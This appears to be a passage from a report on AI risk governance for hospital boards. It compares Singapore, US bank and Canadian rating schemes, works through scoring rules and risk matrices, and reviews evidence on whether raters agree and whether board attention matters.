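In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that adding up a few relevant measures with equal weights often predicts outcomes better than experts who weigh the same facts in their heads. Researchers could check those predictions against later results, such as how well students did, but no hospital has a record of hundreds of AI failures to check its ratings against. Dawes's finding is therefore encouraging for simple ratings, but trustees can't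 use it to decide which factors to include.

### Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions

On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on the risks of AI. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026). *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026) lists MAS's four main expectations: institutions should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of other companies' AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to risk.

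The board and senior management must provide effective oversight of AI risks. Tan reports that this includes setting a clear risk appetite, management frameworks, policies and procedures. MAS gives these duties to both groups jointly, so each institution has to decide which belong to the directors. Setting the risk appetite is an obvious one for the directors, because managers who set their own limits could loosen them whenever a project needed it.

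According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capability on 7 October 2028. This order is sensible because a bank needs to know which systems matter most before it can decide how strictly to control each one.

In the draft it published for comment in November 2025, MAS proposed that institutions give AI a rating that covers at least impact, complexity and reliance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* explains the three terms. Impact is what a failure could do to the institution, its customers and others. Complexity depends on the technology, how the institution applies it and the data it uses.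 Reliance depends on how much autonomy the system has and how far people oversee the process it supports.

At the hospital, the sepsis model would score high on impact and low on complexity, and the note tool would score the other way round. Reliance, the third factor, can change while the software stays the same. For example, the hospital relies more on the note tool if doctors stop reading the notes before they sign them.

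The draft doesn't give a formula for combining impact, complexity and reliance. Each institution would design its own method to suit its business. That flexibility is useful for a supervisor whose rules cover both global banks and small payment firms, but two banks could follow the guidance and still give the same system different ratings.

The draft also calls for two ratings of each system, one before any controls and one after. Suppose the purchasing agent would be high-risk on its own but low-risk if a buyer confirmed every order. If the trustees saw only the second rating, they might leave the agent to management, and nobody above management would check whether the buyer still reads the orders. The rating before controls is therefore better for setting the oversight level, while the rating after controls is more useful for deciding whether to approve the system, since patients will face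 the risk that remains.

The draft also applies proportionality to whole institutions. A firm that barely uses AI needs only basic policies, while one that has built AI into its business processes also needs an inventory and a method for rating materiality, meaning how much each system matters. In March 2026, MAS published a handbook, developed with a group of 24 banks, insurers and other firms, to help with the details. It covers agents as well as older kinds of AI, but MAS still plans to consult the industry in 2027 about what further guidance is needed on agents.

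### Materiality in American bank guidance

American banks have rated their models for much longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued a letter, SR 11-7, which became the standard guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because of a model. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance is not enforceable, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

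The rating in SR 26-2 has two parts. The first is materiality, which depends on a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a matter of judgment. The regulators generally consider a model riskier if the bank uses it to meet legal requirements or to manage its financial risks.

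The second part is inherent risk, which comes from the model itself. It rises with the model's complexity and the number of critical assumptions, and also depends on the quality of the data. MAS's draft uses the same phrase for the risk before controls, so a director who sits on boards in both countries should check which meaning a report intends. The bank then considers inherent risk in light of materiality. A complicated model needs a lot of attention if it sets prices for most of the bank's mortgages, but little if it influences nothing important.

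Either exposure or purpose can make a model material. Suppose a bank uses one model to price $40 billion of mortgages and another to spot money laundering in a small branch network. The second has little exposure, but its legal purpose may be enough to justify rigorous oversight. A bank that averaged the two factors could overlook that need. The regulators also tell banks to list the models they consider immaterial, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that would make them material. A hospital could easily do the same by adding a line to each minor system's inventory entry on what would raise its rating, such as "if anyone uses it to choose treatment".

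Under the guidance, banks should also assess risk in aggregate, because models can share data, assumptions or methods and fail together. Rating each system separately misses this shared risk, for example when the hospital's note tool and purchasing agent run on the same language model.

SR 26-2 leaves out generative and agentic AI. The regulators' only stated reason is that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance would be hard to apply to them anyway. It defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and one of its main checks compares those estimates with real outcomes. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults, but it couldn't use any single later number to judge whether a chatbot gave a customer good advice. The regulators expect banks to use their wider risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance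 doesn't cover.

Under this exclusion, only the hospital's sepsis model would get a rating, and the two systems that the trustees understand least would get none. A bank that used only SR 26-2 to choose what to show its directors would have the same problem, so it needs a second method for generative AI and agents, and a way to compare the results of the two methods.

SR 26-2 also gives no duties to a bank's directors. SR 11-7 made the board ultimately responsible for the framework and expected directors to ensure that model risk stayed within their tolerance. The new guidance calls for clear roles and for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing to get things changed. It does not specify who should be told when the experts and the business disagree about a model. A board can fill that gap by asking for a list of models that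 the bank kept using after its experts objected.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government went further than either supervisor by making the rating a calculation. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire with more than 80 questions, including some about risks, such as how long a decision's effects last and what personal data the system uses, and some about safeguards, such as consultation and data quality checks.

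Each answer earns points. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, give a raw score. The department deducts 15% from the raw score if it earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points, and nothing otherwise. The result places the system on one of four levels. This table lists the approvals from the 2023 version of the directive.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Who must approve the system | Can the system decide alone? |
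|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Nobody beyond the usual managers | Yes |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | Nobody beyond the usual managers | Yes |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and continuing | The senior official who runs the department | No, a person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and permanent | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | No, a person makes the final decision |

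The scheme has several attractions for a board. A system's level determines which approvals it needs, and departments have to publish their results, so outsiders can dispute an answer. The highest body reviews only the few systems at the highest level.

The deduction for safeguards is less attractive. Suppose a system has a raw score of 58%. With 80% of the safeguard points, its final score is about 49%, so it falls to Level II and no longer needs the senior official's approval. With 79%, it stays at Level III. A department could therefore avoid needing that approval by claiming one more safeguard.

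The deduction also lowers the scores of the riskiest systems most, because 15% of a high score is more than 15% of a low one. A system can drop from Level IV to Level III if its raw score is between 76% and 88%, which is about half of the Level IV range. It can drop from Level II to Level I only if its raw score is between 26% and 29%. Ministers would presumably want to know about a Level IV system even if it has good safeguards, since only those safeguards protect people from permanent harm. A hospital board that copied the questionnaire should consider safeguards when deciding whether to approve a system, but not when deciding whether to review it.

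Adding up many answers can also hide a serious one. Suppose a questionnaire has 100 risk points, 20 of them for harm to the person affected. A system that could do permanent harm might get all 20 of those but only 4 of the other 80, because it is simple, uses little data and affects few people. Its score of 24% would put it at Level I, although the description of Level IV fits it much better.

| | Singapore | US bank guidance | Canada |
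|---|---|---|---|
| Who and what it covers | All financial institutions and all forms of AI | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets; no generative AI or agents | Federal departments' automated decisions |
| What goes into the rating | Impact, complexity and reliance (2025 draft) | Exposure, purpose and inherent risk | Answers about risks and safeguards |
| How the factors combine | Each institution chooses | By judgment, though high exposure or an important purpose is enough for materiality | Points added up and turned into a percentage |
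| Effect of safeguards | One rating before them and one after (2025 draft) | No set deduction | 15% off the raw score if safeguards earn at least 80% |
| Role of the most senior body | The board and senior management set risk appetite and policies | No duties for directors | Ministers approve Level IV systems |
| Start | October 2027 and October 2028 | April 2026 | 2019 |

### Scoring the hospital's three systems

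A small example makes it easier to see how much depends on the rule for combining scores. The trustees could ask management to score each system from 1 to 4 on four factors, using a scale like this one, which is invented:

| Score | Intended use: the worst likely result of a mistake | Kind of AI | Added risk | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wasted time or money | Predictive and easy to explain | None, or safer than before | Testing |
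| 2 | Minor harm, or a wrong record | Predictive and hard to explain | Slight | Pilot |
| 3 | Serious but treatable harm | Generative | Clear, or unknown | Full use |
| 4 | Death or permanent harm | Can act by itself | Large | Full use, with no easy way back |

Management might then produce these scores:

| System | Use | Kind | Added risk | Stage | Total | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
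| Note tool | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Sepsis model | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Purchasing agent | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

The note tool comes first if the trustees go by the total score, but last if they go by the highest single score. The facts and scores are the same either way, so which system gets the committee's time depends only on which rule the trustees choose.

Other rules give still other results:

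| Rule | Note tool | Sepsis model | Purchasing agent | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 10 | 9 | 9 | Note tool |
| Add them, counting use twice | 12 | 13 | 10 | Sepsis model |
| Add them, counting kind three times | 16 | 11 | 17 | Purchasing agent |
| Multiply them | 36 | 16 | 12 | Note tool |
| Take the highest | 3 | 4 | 4 | Sepsis model and purchasing agent |

A manager who knew the scores before choosing the weights could put any of the three systems first. The trustees should therefore set the rule before management scores anything, and management should need their consent to change it.

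### Adding scores or taking the worst

Adding the scores allows a low one to offset a high one. The sepsis model scores 4 for use, which means that a mistake can kill, but the low score for its simple technology offsets much of this. That simplicity does not help a patient whose sepsis the model misses. On the same scale, a system that scored 4, 1, 1 and 1 would total 7, less than the 8 for a system that scored 2 on every factor.

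The totals also depend on the numbers chosen, somewhat arbitrarily, for the scale. The scores only put systems in order. A 4 for use is worse than a 3, but nobody has established that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 1 to 2. If the hospital gave the worst grade 10 points instead of 4, the totals would be 10 for the note tool and 15 for each of the others. The order would reverse, even though every system's grades stayed the same. Taking the highest score avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the grades.

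Taking the highest score has its own serious weakness, because it gives too many systems the top rating. Suppose 20% of systems score 4 on each of the four factors and the factors are independent. The share with at least one 4 is then 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, which is about 35 of the hospital's sixty systems. A committee could not study that many properly. If only 5% score 4 on each factor, the share falls to about 19%, or 11 systems, which a committee that meets quarterly could manage. A board that uses this rule has to define a score of 4 narrowly, and it should be reluctant to add factors, since each new one gives every system another way to get the top rating.

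The highest score can also stay the same while the danger grows. The purchasing agent scores 4 for its kind of AI during testing, and its highest score would still be 4 once it placed every order alone. Its total, however, would rise. If all three systems reached full use and nothing else changed, the agent would have the highest total, 11, and the other two would have 10 each.

Both rules treat the four factors as separate facts, but a system's purpose, kind and stage are reasons to expect a certain amount of harm, and added risk is an estimate of that harm. Someone who gives the purchasing agent a 3 for added risk probably does so partly because it is an agent, and then counts that fact again under kind. One way to avoid double counting is to base a provisional rating on the other three factors and replace it with measured added risk once there is good evidence.

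Where management has real quantities, the trustees should ask for those instead of scores. If the note tool harmed one patient in every 10,000 visits and the hospital had 200,000 visits a year, the tool would harm about 20 patients a year. If the sepsis model led to two extra missed cases a year, the trustees could compare 20 mostly mild injuries with two that might be fatal. They might disagree about which is worse, but discussing harm to patients would be much more useful than arguing over whether a score of 10 is really more than a score of 9.

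A reasonable compromise is to let the highest score set a minimum level of oversight and to use the total only to order the agenda within that level. The sepsis model and the purchasing agent would both go to a board committee. Their totals are the same, so the trustees would need another way to order them, and the sepsis model should probably go first because it is already affecting patients. The committee should see all four scores as well as the rating, so that it knows to ask about missed cases when a system scores 4 for use, and about what the agent can do before a person steps in when it scores 4 for kind.

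### Where benefit belongs

Subtracting expected benefit from the risk score would be the easiest way to include it, but this would reduce oversight most for the systems with the highest expected benefit. Suppose management scores expected benefit at 3 for the note tool, 4 for the sepsis model and 2 for the purchasing agent. The totals would fall to 7, 5 and 7, and the sepsis model would get the least oversight.

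Adding benefit is better, because a system the hospital depends on for large gains deserves attention. The totals would be 13, 13 and 11. But the trustees could no longer tell whether a 13 meant a dangerous system or a safe one that the hospital had spent a lot of money on. Each would need different questions, perhaps from different committees.

The minimum factors in MAS's draft do not include any benefits. Under the American guidance, some benefits count indirectly, because exposure rises with a model's effect on the business. A model that earns a bank a lot of money is therefore more likely to be material.

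Scoring benefit separately from risk avoids both problems. The quality committee would use the risk rating to decide how closely to watch for harm, and the finance committee would use the benefit score to choose which projects must report whether they delivered the expected benefit. A low benefit score would not reduce the oversight level. The board would consider both scores when deciding whether to approve a risky system.

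### Turning ratings into board decisions

A rating is useful only if something happens because of it. On the ladder of oversight levels, the hospital might use the highest score like this:

| Highest score | Minimum oversight | Hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inventory only | None of the three |
| 2 | Management review | None of the three |
| 3 | Yearly report to a board committee | Note tool |
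| 4 | Committee approval before the system moves to its next stage | Sepsis model, purchasing agent |

The trustees could add a rule that any system with two scores of 4 goes to the full board. They should also list the events that require a new score, such as a new use, a major update, the end of a human check or the start of the next stage.

*Governing AI in Ontario hospitals* (Watts, Newell and Ip, 2026), from the Canadian law firm Osler, provides a more detailed model, with a sample AI policy that a hospital board can adopt and a resolution for adopting it. Watts began the work while helping a hospital prepare for accreditation, after finding that neither the accreditation standards nor a hospital insurer's standards included AI among the things a board should oversee.

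The policy puts every AI system in one of four risk tiers, and more senior people have to approve the riskier ones:

| System | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Low-risk operational tools | The chief information officer or chief technology officer |
| Clinical decision support and autonomous diagnostic AI | The chief executive, after a senior medical officer endorses it |
| Agentic AI | The board, by a resolution passed in advance |
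| Certain prohibited uses | Nobody |

Watts and colleagues also divide AI into two streams by purpose. The audit or finance committee oversees operational AI, such as tools for scheduling and supply chains. The quality committee oversees clinical AI, such as tools that draft notes or predict when a patient will get worse. A committee of managers, which reports to the chief executive, does the daily work.

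The purchasing agent would therefore belong to the operational stream, which Watts and colleagues consider less risky, but it would need a vote of the whole board because it is an agent. The sepsis model would need only the chief executive's approval and a senior doctor's endorsement. In effect, the policy rates a system by its worst factor, and it treats the power to act as worse than a use in which mistakes can kill.

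That rule is defensible in 2026, when hospitals have little experience with agents and even financial supervisors are still working out what to say about them. It may not be practical for long. If suppliers added agents to twenty of the hospital's sixty systems, the board would need to pass twenty resolutions, including some for agents that only book meeting rooms. It would not vote on a system that diagnosed patients from their scans unless that system included an agent. A board could keep the rule but exempt agents whose actions are cheap and easy to reverse, and add a vote for clinical systems that act on a diagnosis before a doctor has seen it.

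The reporting rules are easier to adopt unchanged. Management sends the board a report on AI twice a year and a fuller one on performance and compliance every year, and must notify it of a material incident within 48 hours. The template for the yearly report covers the inventory, the results of each stream, whether suppliers have kept to their contracts and whether management followed its own process. It ends with a signed attestation.

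The policy leaves a few decisions to the directors, and these are probably a better use of their time than scoring AI systems. They decide whether to adopt the four tiers, how serious an incident must be before management tells them, and how willing they are to use the riskiest systems. They also decide how much to spend on training directors, executives and staff, and whether to require independent testing of high-risk clinical AI or accept the supplier's word. A small hospital in northern Ontario would make the same decisions as a large teaching hospital in Toronto, but would need a simpler process to carry them out.

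Even if directors make all of these decisions well, the ratings will still depend on who fills in the scores. If one reviewer gave the note tool's technology a 2 instead of a 3, all three of the hospital's systems would have a total of 9. If another gave the sepsis model a 3 for use, because a nurse would usually notice a missed case in time to treat it, the model's highest score would be 3. That one change would move the model from committee approval to a yearly report.

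## Whether different people give the same system the same rating

The hospital's trustees need to know how often two people would rate the same system differently. The best test would be to have several people rate the same AI systems using the same rules, then compare their ratings. Such tests seem rare for AI. More often, one team has classified many systems and counted the ones it could not classify.

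### Systems that experts could not place

An early attempt, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), assessed 106 systems against the drafts of the EU's law. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, took the systems, which covered ten business functions, from a public library of examples. It assessed whether the law would count each system as AI, whether the law would apply to it, whether its use was prohibited and whether it was high-risk.

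| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been from 18% to 58%. The doubtful cases were concentrated in certain functions. The team was unable to classify seven of the ten systems for accounting and finance, compared with one of the fourteen for marketing and sales. Much of the doubt came from phrases such as "safety component". The team could not tell whether software that predicts when a machine will need repair counted as one, because such software is often not part of the machine.

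The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* applied the final law to 2,451 uses of AI at 628 German startups. Software collected descriptions of the startups' products from the web, five language models classified each use by vote, and two people checked the results. The institute gave each startup the class of its riskiest use. It could not classify 69 startups, or 11%. Of the other 559, 25.4% had a high-risk use.

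The drop in the share rated unclear, from 40% to 11%, does not show that the law became clearer. A startup with one obviously high-risk product is classed as high-risk, even if its other products are hard to classify. The institute also ignored the exemptions in Article 6(3), which would have required many more difficult judgments.

Counting startups rather than applications also makes high-risk AI look more common. The institute says its result far exceeds the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, but the startups had about four uses each. If 7% of uses were high-risk and were spread randomly among the startups, about 25% of startups would have at least one (1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25), so the two figures may not conflict.

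Some of the 69 startups had unclear risk ratings only because their websites left out a necessary fact. One sold software that tracks people's movements on video, and the reviewers could not tell whether it could also identify them. A hospital can ask its supplier for such facts before rating a product, but in some cases a small detail will still change the rating. For example, software that plans staff shifts may be low-risk if it uses only the expected number of customers, but it can easily become high-risk if it uses facts about individual employees.

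### How often raters agree

The institute does not report how often its two reviewers disagreed with each other. The software's rating matched their final decision for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%. The software rated 197 startups high-risk, and the reviewers moved 55 of them to a lower class. The software missed none that the reviewers rated high-risk. But the reviewers saw the software's ratings before giving their own, which probably made them agree with it more often.

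*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* has a proper measure of agreement between people, although its raters sorted legal requirements instead of AI systems. In this 2026 paper, four raters independently put 87 requirements from the AI Act into three categories. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.69. The formula is:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

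A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Given the sizes of the three categories, the kappa of 0.69 suggests that two raters agreed on roughly 80% of the requirements. A similar statistic for pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. Raters agreed most about duties to keep documents and least about which requirements pointed to risks specific to AI. Rating real systems is probably harder, because raters also have to find out what each system does.

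Trustees should ask for kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, as well as the percentage of agreement. When most systems are low-risk, the percentage can be high even if raters disagree about which ones are high-risk. Suppose two managers rate the hospital's sixty systems and each calls six high-risk, but only three systems are on both lists. The managers agree on 54 systems, or 90%. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.44. Half of the systems that one manager would send to the board would not reach it if the other manager did the rating.

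*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied the kind of employees who would classify AI systems in a large company. Seventy-eight employees, with varied jobs and knowledge of the law, classified systems using an online questionnaire. The researchers watched eleven of them, and ten of those later answered a survey. Only half of the ten felt confident about using the questionnaire on their own.

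Of the 67 people who worked unobserved, 21 had trouble with particular questions. Nine mentioned having to know whether another EU law already required an outside assessment of the product. In the observed sessions, several people answered the questions about prohibited uses by imagining how somebody might misuse the system, and often misclassified it as a result. The study did not test whether two people would give the same system the same class.

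### Employers who decide whether a law applies

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use covered hiring tools to have them audited for bias, publish the results and notify applicants. Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to them, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one of them would have to get an audit.

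For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

These numbers do not prove that employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right. Their sample was also mostly employers that recruit from one university.

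The published results were suspiciously good, though. Only nine of 386 comparisons between groups of applicants gave a ratio below 80%, which American regulators treat as a sign of possible discrimination. In related interviews, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Gerchick et al. (2025) later found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In December 2025, the New York State comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city staff had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. This is close to a test of two raters on the same cases. The city's staff had not used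 their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review could have identified employers that had wrongly decided the law did not apply to them. The city relied mostly on complaints to find such employers, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency saw no evidence of widespread violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency accepted most of the recommendations but declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint.

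The hospital could have the same problem if management recorded only the systems that needed review. The trustees should require a short written reason whenever somebody decides that a rule does not apply, so that another person can check it.

### Official reviews of federal labels

American agencies decide which of their own AI uses are "high-impact" under M-25-21. The Department of Veterans Affairs applies the label more than any other agency. But according to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026), clinicians there were using two general chatbots for patient documentation, and the department had labelled neither high-impact. FedScoop reports that the department's inspector general found risks to patient safety and a limited ability to monitor errors. The department was also piloting a tool made for drafting clinical notes, which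 seemed to have more governance in place, so oversight of the same kind of work depended on which product a clinician used.

Some agencies changed labels or listings around the April 2026 deadline for meeting the government's minimum practices. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Environmental Protection Agency had removed the label from a records system, and the Energy Department from two Copilot products at a national laboratory. Veterans Affairs kept the label on four systems but listed them as retired or not yet deployed, which also exempted them from the practices. Any of these changes may be correct, since a laboratory may well use Copilot only for office work. But the agencies made them just when the label was about to require more work.

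Among the uses that Brookings matched between 2024 and 2025, only eight gained a high-impact label, while 32 lost their earlier one.

Some systems never get a label because nobody lists them. GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the IRS's inventory omitted several AI tools that officials said were meant to help build criminal cases. Officials at the Small Business Administration believed for years that they had no AI uses to report, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026). The Agriculture Department lists about 84 uses but depends on staff to report them once a year. Its inspector general warned that this can create "a false sense of security", according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*.

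These reviews show that agencies mislabel and overlook systems, but not how often. Inspectors tend to look where they expect problems, so the share of wrong labels among all 3,611 federal uses could be much lower than these cases suggest.

### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Raters can agree and still rank systems wrongly if their method is faulty. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox explains in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that because each cell covers a range of values, a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a small risk above a large one.

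Suppose the hospital uses this grid:

| Chance in a year | Loss under $100,000 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Loss over $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

The purchasing agent has a 12% chance of wasting $110,000, so its rating is medium. A billing system has a 9% chance of losing $900,000, so its rating is low. But the expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the amount, is $13,200 for the agent and $81,000 for the billing system. The trustees would spend their time on the agent, although the billing system's expected loss is about six times as large.

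The errors can be systematic when the worst failures are also the rarest, as they often are in hospitals. A simpler grid, for example, might rate a risk as low if its chance is under 50% and its loss is under $500,000, medium if only one is over its threshold, and high if both are.

| Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $100,000 | $65,000 | Medium |
| 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
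| 10% | $650,000 | $65,000 | Medium |

Here the low-rated risk is more than twice as large as either medium-rated risk. Cox showed that in such cases a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. He also found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

Cox's criticism also helps explain why raters disagree. If a wrong medicine order usually causes a short delay but occasionally kills someone, two raters who both follow the instructions may enter different severities, one based on the delay and the other on the death.

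People who use matrices can reply that hospitals seldom know the probabilities, and that trustees may reasonably care more about one death than about many small losses that add up to the same amount. These are fair reasons to use a matrix for a first sort, as long as raters record the estimate behind each grade so that the trustees can compare the 9% and the 12% directly.

### Making ratings more reliable

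Written examples are the easiest remedy. In Schnitzer and colleagues' study, participants opened definitions and examples more often than any other kind of help, and rated them highly. This suggests that people want examples, but it doesn't show that examples make their answers more accurate. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) describes the European Commission's draft guidelines, which include examples from various sectors. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) contains 641 classified systems, most of them industrial, but does not account for the Article 6(3) exemptions.

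The hospital would probably learn more from a page of its own borderline cases. The page could explain, for example, why a tool that books appointments in the order they were requested is low-risk but one that orders them by urgency is not. Management could test the page by having several people rate the same ten systems with and without it.

There is better evidence for using a second reviewer. The comptroller's auditors found many potential problems that city staff had missed, and the German reviewers corrected 58 of the software's 559 labels. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the serious systems and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only 4% of them. Their mistakes won't be independent if both rely on the same sales brochure, or if the second sees the first one's rating. The second reviewer should therefore rate the system before comparing ratings with the first, and the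 higher rating should stand until they settle any disagreement.

Software could provide a cheap extra rating. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an automated system found 88% of the high-risk cases in a set of written scenarios, and 82% of the cases it rated high-risk were high-risk. It was less accurate at separating limited from minimal risk. Descriptions of real systems are incomplete, so the hospital should expect worse results and not let software lower a rating that a person has given.

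A second reviewer who sees only the high-rated systems cannot find dangerous ones that somebody rated too low, but random checks of the low-rated systems can. Suppose the hospital has 40 low-rated systems and four of them deserve a higher rating. Checking ten at random gives about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. If the ten checks find nothing, as many as nine of the 40 could still plausibly have the wrong rating, so the checks are better for finding a problem than for ruling one out. The federal inspectors' findings support looking among systems without a high-impact label, although none of the reviews described here tested random checks.

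Automatic escalation removes some of the judgment by sending every system with a certain use to a higher tier. M-25-21 does this weakly, because an agency can overturn the presumption in writing, as agencies did for 110 uses. Those decisions are at least on record, whereas in New York an employer could decide the law didn't apply without telling anyone.

Escalation will also send some harmless systems to the board. The German software labelled every startup that reviewers considered high-risk as high-risk, but it did the same to 49 of the 270 they considered low-risk. No study here compares the harm prevented with the time wasted. A narrow trigger that is easy to verify should waste less time. "Any tool whose text goes into a patient's record" is a better trigger than "any tool that influences care", because two people are much more likely to agree on whether a tool meets it. The better trigger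 would cover the note tool and a general chatbot that doctors had started using to write notes.

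## Whether board attention changes results

A reliable rating can get the right AI systems onto the trustees' agenda, but patients gain only if the trustees then do something that management would not have done without them. To do that, trustees need enough time, knowledge and usable information. Surveys of directors cover these needs fairly well, but there is much less evidence on whether organisations get better results when their boards pay attention.

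### Time and knowledge

In January and February 2025, Deloitte surveyed 695 people in 56 countries, 84% of them board members and the rest executives. Of these, 66% said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, and 33% were unhappy with the time their boards spent on it. Both figures were 13 percentage points lower than in mid-2024. Some of that improvement could come from a change in who answered, since the earlier survey had only 468 respondents.

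The time a board sets aside for AI is a poor guide to what it does with that time. Sandlin and colleagues report a 2025 National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) survey of 211 respondents. More than 62% of their boards had set aside time to discuss AI, but only 21% had done an audit of where their companies used it, so at least four in ten had set aside time without doing an audit. Only 23% had assessed how AI might disrupt the company's business, and about 11% had approved a yearly budget for AI projects.

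The more recent figures are similar. Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026) reports that 26% of 772 directors and executives surveyed in late 2025 said their boards discussed AI at every meeting. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), published in September, 71% of about 600 directors of American public companies named AI as a skill their boards needed to strengthen. They could pick up to three skills, so the 71% shows how high a priority AI is, not how many boards are ignorant of it. According to EconoTimes' *Directors Make AI Oversight a 2027 Priority as Just 28% Feel Prepared* (2026), NACD reported in December that 28% of directors felt very or fully prepared to oversee AI, and 19% were very or extremely confident in their board's process for overseeing it. The article gives no sample size.

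All these directors rated themselves or their own boards. A director who knows very little about AI may not realise how much there is to ask, so a good training course could make directors feel less prepared.

PwC and The Conference Board surveyed 523 executives for *Board effectiveness* (2026). Of these, 47% said their directors sat on too many other boards, and 34% said the board was not keeping pace with digital change. But 70% also wanted the board to spend more time on American politics, and 43% wanted more time on supply chains. Any extra time on AI has to come from other subjects or from directors' other commitments.

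### Why the published figures differ

Several widely quoted figures describe how many of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, have board oversight of AI, but they measure different things.

| Source | Share | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 39% | Any of: a committee, a director with AI expertise, or an ethics board | 2024 |
| Niemann | 48% | AI risk mentioned as part of the board's oversight of risk | 2025 |
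| Niemann | 44% | AI mentioned in directors' qualifications | 2025 |
| Niemann | 40% | At least one board committee in charge of AI | 2025 |
| JD Supra | Nearly half | A particular committee in charge of AI | February 2026 |

The 39% in McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* uses a much broader definition than the 40% from Niemann (2025), who works at the accounting firm EY, so the similar figures don't show that nothing changed in a year. On Niemann's definition, the share rose from 11% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. The "nearly half" that JD Supra published may reflect later filings or generous rounding. Morrison (2025), in *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*, notes that EY examined 80 companies' filings up to July 2025. EY's 40% is therefore about 32 companies, and eight more would make it half.

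These are also counts of what companies chose to disclose. Morrison splits the 44% into companies that said they had a director with AI expertise (35%) and companies that said they wanted one (15%), with some saying both. Niemann adds that most companies that added AI experience to directors' biographies did so for people already on the board, which means the share can rise without anyone joining a board.

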